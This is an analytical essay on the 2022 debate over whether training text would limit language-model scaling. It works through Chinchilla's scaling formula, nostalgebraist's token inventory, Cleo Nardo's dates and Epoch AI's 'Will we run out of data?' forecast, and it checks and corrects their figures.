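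The last limit, and the most important for the question of a data shortage, is that the runs behind the scaling analysis used less than one pass over the corpus, so nearly every token was new to the model. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for a trillion fresh tokens as for a hundred billion tokens repeated ten times. Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text. Its 1.4 trillion tokens equalled about 60 per cent of MassiveText, but DeepMind did not draw on all sources equally. Training made 1.24 passes over the main collection of web pages and 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, but used only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the code. Hoffmann and colleagues left the effect of repeated passes to future work.

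## The argument that text was the limit, spring to autumn 2022

DeepMind published its token requirements without saying how much text existed, and for several months few readers asked. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum for following and forecasting AI research, and it was mostly about compute. One reader worked out from DeepMind's table that Gopher had received only 6 per cent of the compute that a compute-optimal model of its size would need. Others debated whether the result should make people expect advanced AI sooner. A given level of performance now took less compute, which suggested they should. But some forecasts assumed that an advanced model would need to be comparable in size to the human brain, and under the new rule such a model would need more training than the forecasters had allowed for. One participant thought the compute savings should count for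 more, and mentioned only in brackets that finding the data might become a practical problem.

Some early readers expected that getting enough text would be easy. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a post from the week after the paper, listed reasons why the new recipe would encourage spending on language models. It argued that smaller models are cheaper to run and easier to train, and that more data "seems to not be a problem in the medium term". Another reader thought that collecting good text would be far easier than spreading larger models over thousands of machines. Neither gave an estimate. Chinchilla's training text already equalled about 60 per cent of MassiveText, so even doubling it would have required new sources or more repetition.

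The supply of text came up more directly in *What would a 10T Chinchilla cost*, which asked about a model with 10 trillion parameters. Several people had reportedly said that such a model, trained by DeepMind's rule, would be "pretty terrifying". According to one answer, the model would have about 143 times Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, so it would need 143 times the text and 143 × 143, or about 20,000, times the compute. If Chinchilla cost $1 million to $5 million to train, the larger model would cost $20 billion to $100 billion.

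The same answer dismissed this plan because too little text was available, though it gave no figure for the supply. It proposed instead to make the model 143 times larger and only double the text, using 286 times Chinchilla's compute. DeepMind's parametric formula predicts that the loss would fall from 1.937 to 1.840. That is about half the improvement the full plan would bring, for 1.4 per cent of its compute.

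Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. In April 2022, Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues explained in *PaLM* that they had stopped there because parts of their corpus would otherwise have begun to repeat. They did not know how much a large model would gain from repeated text compared with new text. They continued training a 62-billion-parameter version on repeated text, and *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes the gains as small, and weaker than those from fresh tokens.

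Repetition of this kind can begin long before a developer runs out of text. The developer decides what share of the training tokens to take from each source, so small sources with large shares run out early. The table below shows this for MassiveText, using the shares that Rae and colleagues chose for Gopher. The last column is the number of tokens in each source divided by its share.

| Source | Tokens in the source | Share of training text | Training tokens before it repeats |
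|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% | 200 billion |
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 48% | 1.1 trillion |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 billion | 10% | 1.8 trillion |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% | 2.1 trillion |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 6.8 trillion |
| GitHub (code) | 422 billion | 3% | 14 trillion |

DeepMind could have delayed the first repeats by taking less from Wikipedia and the web and more from news and code. But it had tuned each source's share to get the best test results, so a different mixture might have produced a worse model. PaLM's limit of 780 billion tokens likewise applied only to the mixture Google had chosen. It showed that Google's preferred sources were running low at that scale, but not how much other text Google could have used.

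### nostalgebraist's calculation

On 31 July 2022 nostalgebraist, who had written in 2020 about the conflict between OpenAI's scaling laws, published an essay called *chinchilla's wild implications*. It became the best-known argument that text was the limit. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues called it popular and said it used DeepMind's fitted values to illustrate the idea that developers might be "running out of data".

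The argument begins with DeepMind's parametric formula for loss, which adds a model-size term and a data term to a fixed minimum. The blogger nostalgebraist applied this formula to real models. The last row of the table shows how PaLM's compute would best be divided between model size and data, according to the same formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
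|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 |
| Best split of PaLM's compute | 63 billion | 6.7 trillion | 0.087 | 0.105 | 1.882 |

Gopher's model-size term is 0.052. If DeepMind had kept the same 300 billion tokens and added parameters without limit, the loss would have fallen by at most that much. The data term is almost five times as large, so most of the possible improvement had to come from more text.

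Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, so its model-size term is larger, but its data term is lower by a greater amount. Its predicted loss is 0.057 below Gopher's for about the same training compute, which means it gives the correct next token about 6 per cent more probability on average. Since 0.057 is more than Gopher's whole model-size term, nostalgebraist concluded that no model trained on Gopher's data, however large, could beat Chinchilla. Jurassic-1, GPT-3 and MT-NLG had used no more text than Gopher, so the conclusion applied to them as well. If the formula was right, developers had been competing to build larger models when no increase in size alone could match Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters.

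The margin behind this claim is so thin that rounding alone can change the answer. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.941, less than 0.005 above Chinchilla's. With DeepMind's more precise exponents, a model trained on the same tokens would have a lower predicted loss than Chinchilla if it had more than about 120 trillion parameters. Nobody was close to building a model that large, so the practical advice to use more text was sound, but the formula could not support the words "however large".

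The formula predicted a loss for PaLM only 0.013 lower than Chinchilla's, though PaLM took more than four times as much compute to train. PaLM was almost twice Gopher's size, but about 85 per cent of its predicted improvement over Gopher came from the extra text. According to the formula, the best use of PaLM's compute was a model with 63 billion parameters trained on 6.7 trillion tokens. That model would be smaller than Chinchilla and trained on nearly five times as much text, and its predicted loss is 0.042 lower than PaLM's.

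The requirement of 6.7 trillion tokens comes from the parametric fit, which gives a higher figure at this scale than DeepMind's other two methods. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to Approach 1, the best use of PaLM's compute is a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. By either method, PaLM was too large and had too little text, but the two estimates of how much text it should have had differ by a factor of more than two. That difference matters a great deal when the requirement is compared with the supply of text.

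The argument also depends on loss being the right thing to minimise. In the spring, one reader had objected that a developer might need much more text to reach the lowest loss on a given budget, but not to build a generally capable model. The reader noted that large models learn more from each token, even when developers stop training them early. Chinchilla's test results only partly address this objection, because its lower loss brought little or no gain on common-sense questions.

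### An inventory of text

If the models of 2022 should have had trillions more tokens, developers would have needed to find them. nostalgebraist read papers about large language models to learn whether they could, and found the answer surprisingly hard to get. Developers described at length how they had scaled their models but said much less about their text. They rarely explained where their web pages came from or how many more they could have collected.

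Web pages were the largest uncertainty. DeepMind's main web collection, MassiveWeb, had 506 billion tokens after filtering, while the filtered web collection that Google had built for GLaM, an earlier model, had only 143 billion. Google might have collected fewer pages or discarded more of them, and the published descriptions did not show which. If it had collected fewer, it could collect more, but if it had discarded more, text that met its standard was scarcer than DeepMind's figure suggested, and collecting more pages would yield less.

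MassiveText included four million books with 560 billion tokens, while the GLaM collection included 390 billion tokens from books. Neither company said how it had chosen its books, so outsiders also could not tell whether it had used nearly all the digitised books it could get or a convenient sample.

nostalgebraist was more definite about specialised text. Most public code is on GitHub, which several groups had already copied on a large scale. DeepMind's copy had 422 billion tokens after filtering, and nostalgebraist thought a generous estimate of the total might be a trillion. Physicists and mathematicians post most of their papers to arXiv, a free online archive. Developers had already collected almost all of it, about 21 billion tokens or 1.5 per cent of what Chinchilla was trained on, so arXiv could supply little more.

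On generous assumptions, nostalgebraist estimated that the known sources held about 3.2 trillion tokens in total, some 850 billion more than MassiveText alone. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model of 160 billion parameters, which would take about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Google had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on PaLM, so a developer with slightly more compute could have used the entire inventory in one training run. By the parametric fit, even PaLM's compute would have been best used on twice as much text as the inventory held.

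The figure of 3.2 trillion tokens was the sum of the text described in the literature, which was mostly text that a few companies had chosen to collect and keep. It was not presented as a measurement of all the text in the world. In the essay, nostalgebraist concluded that the papers were too vague to show whether developers were running out of general text, and was confident about scarcity only for specialised text such as code and scientific papers.

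### Under-used text and exhausted text

Readers of the essay often treated two claims about data as one. The first was that developers in 2022 had trained their models on much less text than they could have used. The second was that the world's supply of text would soon run out. Either claim can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

DeepMind had built Chinchilla by using more of a corpus it already owned, which was strong evidence that developers had under-used text, however much text existed elsewhere. Showing that text would run out also required an estimate of the total supply, a forecast of how fast training budgets would grow, and a reason to think developers could not reuse text or find a substitute. nostalgebraist's inventory was a first attempt to estimate the supply, and its author doubted the result.

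PaLM's budget shows how different the two problems were in size. The table uses DeepMind's published formula to compare the best model when text is unlimited with the best model when developers have only 3.2 trillion tokens and can train a model on each token only once.

| Compute | Best model with unlimited text | Predicted loss | Best model with 3.2 trillion tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
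| PaLM's | 63 billion parameters, 6.7 trillion tokens | 1.882 | 132 billion parameters | 1.887 |
| 10 times PaLM's | 178 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 1.825 | 1.3 trillion parameters | 1.850 |
| 100 times PaLM's | 502 billion parameters, 84 trillion tokens | 1.785 | 13 trillion parameters | 1.834 |

PaLM had a predicted loss of 1.924. Google could have reached 1.887 with the same compute by training a smaller model on all 3.2 trillion tokens nostalgebraist had counted, although no single company necessarily had access to all of them. Unlimited text would have lowered the loss by only another 0.005, so nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement required no more text than nostalgebraist had counted.

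At a hundred times PaLM's compute, the limit on text would be a serious obstacle. The best model under the limit would have 13 trillion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.834. A developer with unlimited text could reach the same loss with only about seven times PaLM's compute, so the shortage would waste more than 90 per cent of the compute. With text still limited, adding more compute would keep lowering the loss, but very slowly and never below 1.819.

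Text was thus the binding constraint in 2022 only in the sense that training Gopher or PaLM on more text would have improved them far more than adding parameters. Developers could have lifted this constraint by using the same compute to train smaller models on more text. A true shortage would begin only when they ran out of text to add, and in mid-2022 nobody had checked how much was available.

### Why more text takes more time

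nostalgebraist also pointed out a difficulty that would remain even if text were plentiful. Scaling laws count operations and treat them all alike. In practice, it matters whether a developer's chips can do the operations at the same time. Engineers can divide a large model among many chips, each of which holds some of the parameters. If they double both the model and the number of chips, training can take about as long as before. They cannot divide the sequence of training steps in this way, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced.

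The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. DeepMind used batches of 3 million tokens for Gopher, rising to 6 million during training. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's batches were half that size. Chinchilla also trained on nearly five times as much text, so it took about nine times as many steps as Gopher. Each step required about an eighth of the computation, so the total was similar. But a smaller step leaves less work to divide among the chips in a large cluster, which makes it harder to keep them all in use.

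Training time grows with the amount of text. DeepMind's table lists 216 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters. With batches of 4 million tokens, training would take 54 million steps. If each step took five seconds, that would be more than eight years, and buying more chips would help only if they made each step faster.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The tokens in a batch all contribute to one adjustment of the parameters. Beyond a certain size, extra tokens are mostly redundant, and the model learns less from each. When Chowdhery and colleagues discussed Chinchilla in the PaLM paper, they were unsure whether batches larger than PaLM's, which had already reached 4 million tokens, would be as efficient. Hoffmann and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic, and cited earlier research suggesting that batches larger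 than theirs were possible. None of these papers located the limit for models of this size. The argument gives developers a reason to prefer larger models and less text than the scaling laws recommend, but it does not establish how much less.

### Private text and other sources

Several people who replied to the essay questioned its inventory, which covered web pages, books, code and other text that developers had put into training datasets. They pointed out that companies such as Google also store enormous numbers of emails and private messages. If developers could train on this material, the supply might be much larger than 3.2 trillion tokens. But storing private messages does not automatically give a company the right to train a model on them, and the model might later reproduce parts of them for strangers.

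Cleo Nardo extended this point to competition in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), a report written on 15 September during a six-hour paid work trial for the research organisation Epoch AI. Nardo expected private text to become a strategic advantage once public text ran out, which would favour Facebook, Google and Apple over OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI, a group that releases its models openly. Governments willing to seize their citizens' data would also have an advantage, so Nardo thought China would do better than the European Union. Nardo also thought that the organisations holding private text on this scale might find it easier to agree on rules among themselves because there were only about a dozen of them.

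A commenter called ESRogs objected that Google owned DeepMind, so the two did not belong on opposite sides. Nardo replied that little information seemed to pass between them, and doubted that Google could legally share its private data. Nardo estimated that Google had spent about $12 million training PaLM and wasted $9 million of it because DeepMind had not shared the Chinchilla results in time. Nardo had only inferred that DeepMind withheld the results. The calculation also used 585 billion training tokens for PaLM instead of the correct 780 billion, but this makes little difference. With the correct number, the formula still implies that Google could have reached the same loss with a little over a quarter of the compute.

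ESRogs expected developers to get around a shortage in another way, by having models write new training text. If developers check this text before using it, for instance by keeping only correct solutions to problems, the checking adds information the model did not have. ESRogs compared the approach to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and predicted that much of the work would go into finding good ways to generate and evaluate text.

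Such checks are much easier in some subjects than in others. Nardo compared two subjects from MMLU, noting that a computer can produce elementary mathematics problems without limit, but not facts about high-school biology. If text became scarce, Nardo therefore expected models to improve faster in subjects with plenty of data than in those with little. Nardo worried that models might learn to do research on making AI more capable much earlier than research on making it safer, because the literature on capability is far larger.

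### Dates for a 3.2-trillion-token limit

Nardo also used nostalgebraist's total to estimate when text would run out. Nardo first fitted trends to 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022 whose size and token count were both public. Training text had grown about 2.3-fold a year and model size threefold. Developers had increased model size a little more slowly than the 2020 recipe advised, and training text a little faster, but they had not followed DeepMind's rule exactly either.

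If this trend continued, training text would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025. If developers switched to DeepMind's rule and compute kept growing at the same rate, training text would grow about 2.8-fold a year and reach the limit in December 2023, about 17 months earlier. After that, developers could spend additional compute only on more parameters. On these assumptions, developers who followed the Chinchilla result would return within two years to building the very large models it had made look wasteful.

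These dates describe a typical language model in the sample, which was much smaller than the leading ones. Nardo's trend for developers who follow DeepMind passes 1.4 trillion tokens of training text only in early 2023, but DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla on that much by March 2022. The same method would therefore put the limit for the largest training runs before December 2023.

The dates also depend on 3.2 trillion tokens being the maximum. Nardo introduced this figure as a supposition, but later in the report described it as nostalgebraist's estimate of all the tokens in publicly available text, and concluded that they would be used up by 2024. nostalgebraist, however, had added up known datasets and said that the total supply was unclear.

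Nardo recognised that a sudden stop was unrealistic. In the calculation, text is free up to 3.2 trillion tokens and infinitely expensive beyond that. In reality, developers would first use the text easiest to collect, then pay more and more for each additional token, whether they collected, bought or generated it. At some point, enlarging the model would be a cheaper way to lower the loss than finding more text. Developers would then choose larger models and less text than DeepMind's rule recommends, but there would be no single date on which text ran out. Nardo planned a further report estimating the amount and price of text from each source.

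### Learning from less text

People learn language from far less text than any of these models. Several replies to nostalgebraist's essay raised this comparison, and it became the main disagreement under Nardo's report. Nardo allowed a person 100,000 words a day for 50 years, which is meant as an upper limit. At two tokens per word this comes to 3.65 billion tokens, about one 380th of Chinchilla's training text. (The report gave 5.48 million, and a commenter pointed out that this was about a thousand times too low.)

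In the highest-rated comment, jacob_cannell took the comparison as evidence against the whole approach. The brain reaches a higher level of language ability with orders of magnitude less data, so jacob_cannell argued that the need for trillions of tokens showed the existing recipe was too inefficient to lead to human-level AI, and that people should have less confidence in scaling laws. The commenter also warned that training models on more of the internet would make their results harder to trust, because more of the test questions would be in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a similar warning about leakage.

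Nardo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The brain has far more connections than any model of the time had parameters, so if parameters were the limit, as the 2020 laws suggested, the comparison gave no hope of an easy improvement. But if models were limited by text, the brain showed that much better learning was possible. Nardo compared language models to a marathon runner who reaches the halfway point in good time and then discovers that her shoelaces are untied. She can go faster by tying them, so her friends should now expect her to finish earlier.

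Both sides oversimplified the comparison with people. Nardo's count leaves out what a person learns by seeing, touching and acting. It also leaves out evolution, which may have given human brains some of what a model has to learn in training. Another count in Nardo's report extends the same 100,000 words a day over two million years of ancestors and comes to 146 trillion tokens, about a hundred times Chinchilla's training text. People therefore need either far less data than Chinchilla or far more, depending on the count.

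Even if large improvements were possible, nobody could say when they would come. A commenter, Paradiddle, objected that runners know how to tie their shoelaces, whereas nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, and research fields can go a long time without the insight they need. Felix Hofstätter thought the timing would become harder to forecast if text ran out within a few years. Forecasters could extrapolate the growth of compute as long as more compute was enough to improve the models. Without more text, progress would depend more on new ideas, and it was much less certain that researchers would keep finding them.

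## Epoch AI's forecast of when text would run out, October and November 2022

Nardo arrived at those dates by treating nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens as the whole supply of text. In October 2022, six researchers at Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022), a forecast with its own estimate of the supply. They predicted that training datasets would grow as large as the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They predicted the same for text of any quality between 2030 and 2050, and for images between 2030 and 2060. They presented the work as an improvement on nostalgebraist's essay, which had estimated the supply but given no dates.

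Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of the largest training dataset and the stock of text in each future year. Datasets were growing much faster than the stock, so the largest dataset would eventually be as large as the stock if both trends continued. The forecast is the date when this would happen, which they called exhaustion. Training does not use text up, so after that date a developer would still have all the text, but could add new text only as fast as people produced it.

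Villalobos and colleagues measured both curves in words. A trillion tokens of English is about 750 billion words, so their figures become about a third larger when converted to tokens for comparison with DeepMind's.

### Two projections of demand

The first projection used a database of more than 200 machine-learning models, 79 of them language models, that Villalobos and Ho had assembled shortly before in *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022). They included models that had at least 1,000 citations, had advanced the state of the art, or had historical or practical importance. They counted only unique words, so a second pass over the same text did not increase a dataset's size. By this measure, language datasets grew roughly ten-million-fold between 1990 and 2022.

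The forecast estimated a doubling time of 15.8 months for this trend, with an interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months. That is growth of about 69 per cent a year. The largest dataset in the sample, for Google's FLAN, had 1.87 trillion words (rounded to 2 trillion in the forecast), or about 2.5 trillion tokens. This is well above the 1.4 trillion tokens on which DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

A trend fitted to three decades may understate recent growth. Villalobos and Ho saw signs that datasets had grown faster since 2014, but thought their sample was too small for them to be confident. Among the 45 language models in Nardo's sample, all published since 2018, datasets grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months.

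Villalobos and colleagues had a different worry, that an abnormal increase in compute had made the trend possible, so their second projection started from compute. According to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, compute used to train machine-learning systems had doubled every six months since the start of the deep-learning era, compared with about every 20 months before. Spending could not outpace the economy by so much for many years, so the projection assumed that growth would eventually slow. It covered a wide range of scenarios, including some in which spending on compute rose to 1 per cent of GDP.

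To project dataset size from compute, Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla result that the best number of training tokens grows as the square root of compute. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, and the best dataset size doubles. If compute later doubles only every 20 months, the best dataset size doubles every 40 months. The dataset size projected from compute therefore grows a little faster than the historical trend at first and much more slowly later.

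### Five estimates of all text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text in the world in five ways and combined the results. The table gives their medians and 90 per cent intervals in trillions of words.

| Model | Main assumptions | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | each person produces 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5 to 50 per cent of them | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
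| Internet users | each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs hold 5 to 40 per cent of the words on the internet | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Indexed websites | tens of billions of sites have 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 | 52 to 6,530 |
| Common Crawl | about half the text in each monthly crawl is new | 96 | 45 to 284 |
| Combined | | 741 | 69 to 71,300 |

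The combined median is 7.4 × 10¹⁴ words, about 370 times the largest dataset of 2022. The upper end of the interval is more than a thousand times the lower end. Villalobos and colleagues said the high values came from the two "highly theoretical" models they trusted least, evidently those for recorded speech and internet users.

They matched three points in the range to who could collect that much text. A single rich company such as Google could very probably obtain about 100 trillion words. All the large technology companies together might have 1,000 trillion. To reach 10,000 trillion, humanity would have to record every text message, phone call and video meeting for years, which they considered far beyond what people would currently accept.

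The five models therefore estimate different things. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but most recorded speech is private. The models also differ in language. Epoch AI's summary of the work describes the total as English text, but the assumptions about speech and internet users apply to speakers of all languages. A developer of English-language models who planned to use public text should have used an estimate near the bottom of the range.

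Villalobos and colleagues modelled the growth in the stock of text by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by a constant number of words per user. They tested the model on monthly submissions to Reddit, where it fitted better than simple exponential growth or an S-shaped curve. The model implied that the stock was growing by about 7 per cent a year and that this rate would fall to 1 per cent by 2100.

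The paper calls this total "low-quality" language data, although it covers good and bad text alike.

### The high-quality estimate

Developers preferred to train on books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages, because models trained on such sources performed better. Villalobos and colleagues noticed that each source has some filter for quality or usefulness. Reviewers check scientific papers, volunteer editors correct Wikipedia, and readers vote for links that developers then use to choose web pages. Villalobos and colleagues used a working definition of high-quality text as text from sources with such a filter.

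They estimated the amount of text in three sources:

- **Books.** Amazon sold 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive held 20 million digital books, which suggested a total of 10 to 30 million. A separate calculation started from the number of books published each year and the fraction that publishers digitise. Averaging the two at 100,000 words a book gave 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words.
- **Papers.** An earlier study had estimated that 114 million scientific articles in English were online in 2014. The number had since grown by about half, to 170 million. At about 6,000 words each, papers held between 600 billion and 1 trillion words.
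- **Code.** Public code archives suggested that GitHub held 21 to 65 terabytes, of which only about a quarter was current source code and the rest was stored history. Counting 200 billion "words" to the terabyte, and allowing for uncertainty, they arrived at 320 billion to 4.2 trillion.

These sources together hold about 3 trillion words. To estimate the total amount of high-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues looked at three existing training collections: the Pile, MassiveText and the text used for PaLM. About half of each was web pages and other material written by internet users. Books made up 15 to 20 per cent, papers 10 to 20 per cent, and code and news less than 10 per cent each. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50 per cent of an ideal collection and scaled up accordingly, which gave 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17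 trillion.

That is about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four times nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would be enough to train a 600-billion-parameter model, which would take about 17 times PaLM's compute.

Villalobos and colleagues misreported nostalgebraist's earlier estimate when they compared it with their own. They wrote that it allowed a compute-optimal model at most 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. But nostalgebraist's estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens is 2.3 times Chinchilla's training text, so a model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would also be 2.3 times as large. The error made nostalgebraist's position look more pessimistic than it was, but it did not affect the new forecast, which used neither number.

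### The dates, and a check by hand

Villalobos and colleagues calculated the probability of exhaustion in each year for every pairing of a demand curve with a stock. The medians and 90 per cent intervals, in decimal years, were:

| Stock | Demand from past growth | Demand from projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

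The two kinds of projection give very similar dates for high-quality text. Their dates for low-quality text differ by eight years because compute growth slows in the second projection. If compute kept doubling every six months, developers would reach the median low-quality stock in about 2031 rather than 2040.

A rough calculation puts the first date more than a year after the published median of mid-2024. The high-quality stock of 9 trillion words was 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset, which the forecast put at 2 trillion words in October 2022. Doubling every 15.8 months, the largest dataset would need 2.17 doublings, or 34 months, to reach 9 trillion words, which gives August 2025. The stock itself was growing at 4 to 5 per cent a year, which would add about three months.

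The starting date probably explains most of the difference. Google published FLAN in September 2021, so the largest dataset in the sample was a year old when the forecast appeared. Counting 34 months from FLAN's publication gives July 2024, which matches the published 2024.5. The same starting date gives late 2032 for low-quality text, near the published 2032.4, again ignoring growth in the stock. Villalobos and colleagues did not describe their starting point in enough detail to confirm this.

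The compute projection can also be reproduced approximately. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size for PaLM's compute in April 2022 was 2.9 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 trillion words. If that size doubled every year, it would reach 9 trillion words in spring 2024, close to the published median of 2024.1.

The published intervals for high-quality text look too narrow. Even if dataset size doubles exactly every 15.8 months, a stock of 4.6 to 17 trillion words puts the date of exhaustion anywhere within a span of about two and a half years. Uncertainty about how fast datasets grow should widen that span further. Yet the interval in the first column spans only 2.2 years, and its upper end implies a 95 per cent chance of exhaustion before October 2025.

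### The definition behind the early date

The dates for high-quality and low-quality text are eight to sixteen years apart, though the demand curves are the same. The high-quality date is earlier only because of the choice of which text to count. The following table shows when the largest dataset would match stocks of different sizes, assuming that it starts at 2 trillion words in September 2021 and doubles every 15.8 months, and that the stocks do not grow.

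| Stock counted | Trillions of words | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text, low estimate | 4.6 | 1.2 | spring 2023 |
| High-quality text, median | 9 | 2.2 | mid-2024 |
| High-quality text, high estimate | 17 | 3.1 | autumn 2025 |
| Common Crawl, median | 96 | 5.6 | early 2029 |
| All text, median | 741 | 8.5 | late 2032 |

The forecast date depends much less on the growth rate than on which text is counted. With the median estimate of the high-quality stock, the date is September 2023 for the shortest doubling time in the paper's interval and June 2025 for the longest. Counting everything in Common Crawl instead of only high-quality text moves the date by more than four years.

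The definition was also the weakest part of the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues said that they had limited insight into the trade-off between quality and quantity, so they deferred to the developers whose datasets they examined. But those developers had chosen their mixtures for training runs of a few hundred billion tokens, a scale at which a team can discard most of the web and still have enough text. Their choices show which text they used first, but are little evidence of how much of the rest would have improved a larger model.

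Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text existed only for books, papers and code. In the scaling step, they inferred the amount of filtered web text by assuming that it and other online writing would remain about half of the mixture, rather than by counting the pages that would pass a quality filter. That half came to roughly 4.5 trillion words, less than 5 per cent of their own median for Common Crawl.

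If a quarter of Common Crawl's text were good enough, instead of 5 per cent, and the stock of other high-quality text stayed at 4.5 trillion words, the total would be about 29 trillion words. On the same assumptions, datasets would not reach that size until late 2026. Nobody in 2022 had shown that either fraction was right, and the choice between them moved the forecast date by more than two years. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, a figure that also allows for training on the same text more than once.

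A shortage of books and papers could still have mattered if web text was a poor substitute for them, a possibility Villalobos and colleagues raised but left open. The early date is best read as a forecast of when developers could no longer enlarge their datasets without changing their mix of sources. Google had already reached this limit in its own collection with PaLM.

### The forecasters' own doubts

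On 10 November 2022 Epoch AI published *Will we run out of ML data?*, a short summary for a wider audience. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that current trends in the use and production of data would continue and that no major innovation would let models learn more from the same data.

The paper lists several ways the forecast could fail. Demand for data might be lower than expected if models learned more efficiently, as programs that play Atari games had recently done, or if technical obstacles, supply problems or reluctance to spend slowed the growth of compute. The supply of data might be larger if developers trained one model on text, images and video together, or used text written by other models, which could make the stock "virtually infinite". Developers might also find reliable automatic ways to pick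 good text out of bad sources. A government or large company could pay for new data, and the paper mentions widespread screen recording and mass surveillance as possibilities.

Villalobos and colleagues also warned that scaling laws had been wrong before, but they misreported the direction of the change in their example. They wrote in a footnote that Kaplan and colleagues advised five times as much training text for each tenfold increase in compute, and that DeepMind later lowered this to three times. In the 2020 paper, the fivefold increase applies to model size, while text increases only about 1.9-fold, so DeepMind had raised the requirement. The mistake does not affect the forecast dates, because the compute projection correctly used the square root. It does weaken the case for their hope that a better scaling law might require less data, since the one revision they cited had increased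 the requirement.

Their most quoted idea, from the post, was that the dates might "in theory" mark a move from a period when compute was the main bottleneck to one when data was. They immediately added that the analysis had serious limitations and that the uncertainty was very high.

Even if the stock and the trends were right, DeepMind's formula predicts only a gradual change at the crossing. With one pass over 12 trillion tokens, the median estimate for high-quality text, the best model at ten times PaLM's compute has a predicted loss of 1.828. With unlimited text it is 1.825, so the shortage would be hard to notice. At a hundred times PaLM's compute, the figures are 1.802 and 1.785, and the limit would roughly triple the compute needed to reach 1.802. The largest runs would have reached that scale in summer 2025 if compute had kept doubling every six months.

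Overall, the authors put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040 at about 20 per cent. They got this number by polling some members of Epoch AI's team and taking the geometric mean of the answers, which gives more weight to low answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 10 and 40 per cent, for example, the geometric mean is 20 per cent rather than 25.

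This 20 per cent is hard to reconcile with the dates without the caveats. Under the model, high-quality text had a 95 per cent chance of running out within three years, but the people who built it thought a serious slowdown within eighteen years was unlikely. They expected developers to find a way around the shortage. Unlabelled text had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently, and they thought many easy improvements probably remained.

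The estimate also concerns a slowdown in scaling, which the post defines by training compute, rather than in AI progress as a whole. If a company short of text kept increasing its compute by building larger models, scaling would not have slowed by this definition, even if each increase brought less improvement.

In a later discussion of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, someone replying for Epoch described a "soft consensus" in the organisation that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute. The respondent expected machine-written text and more efficient learning to make up for any shortage of data, but acknowledged that this rested more on intuition than on rigorous research. Neither the 20 per cent nor the consensus came from the model of supply and demand, so both are only informed opinion.

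In the LessWrong comments on *Will we run out of ML data?*, one reader raised a problem that the forecast had left out. Language models would fill the internet with their own writing, which would then end up in the training text of later models. This had already happened in machine translation, where developers looking for human translations had mistakenly collected web pages translated by Google Translate. Another reader answered that developers could remove machine-written text if they could recognise it, and need not worry about it if they could not. Others objected that text can be poor and still hard to recognise as machine-written, and the reader withdrew the argument. If the objection is right, the number of words online could keep growing while useful new human writing grew more slowly or became harder to find.

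### How the press reported the forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after Epoch AI's post, giving journalists a popular product to connect with the forecast. On 22 December, Ausick (2022) wrote in *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil*, on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., that high-quality language data would run out by 2026. The article reported many of the paper's figures accurately, including the ranges for both stocks, but left out synthetic data, gains in efficiency and the authors' statement that their assumptions were unrealistic. It ended by comparing the dates with an estimate that the world's oil reserves would last until 2052. The comparison is misleading because text, unlike oil, isn't used up and can train later models.

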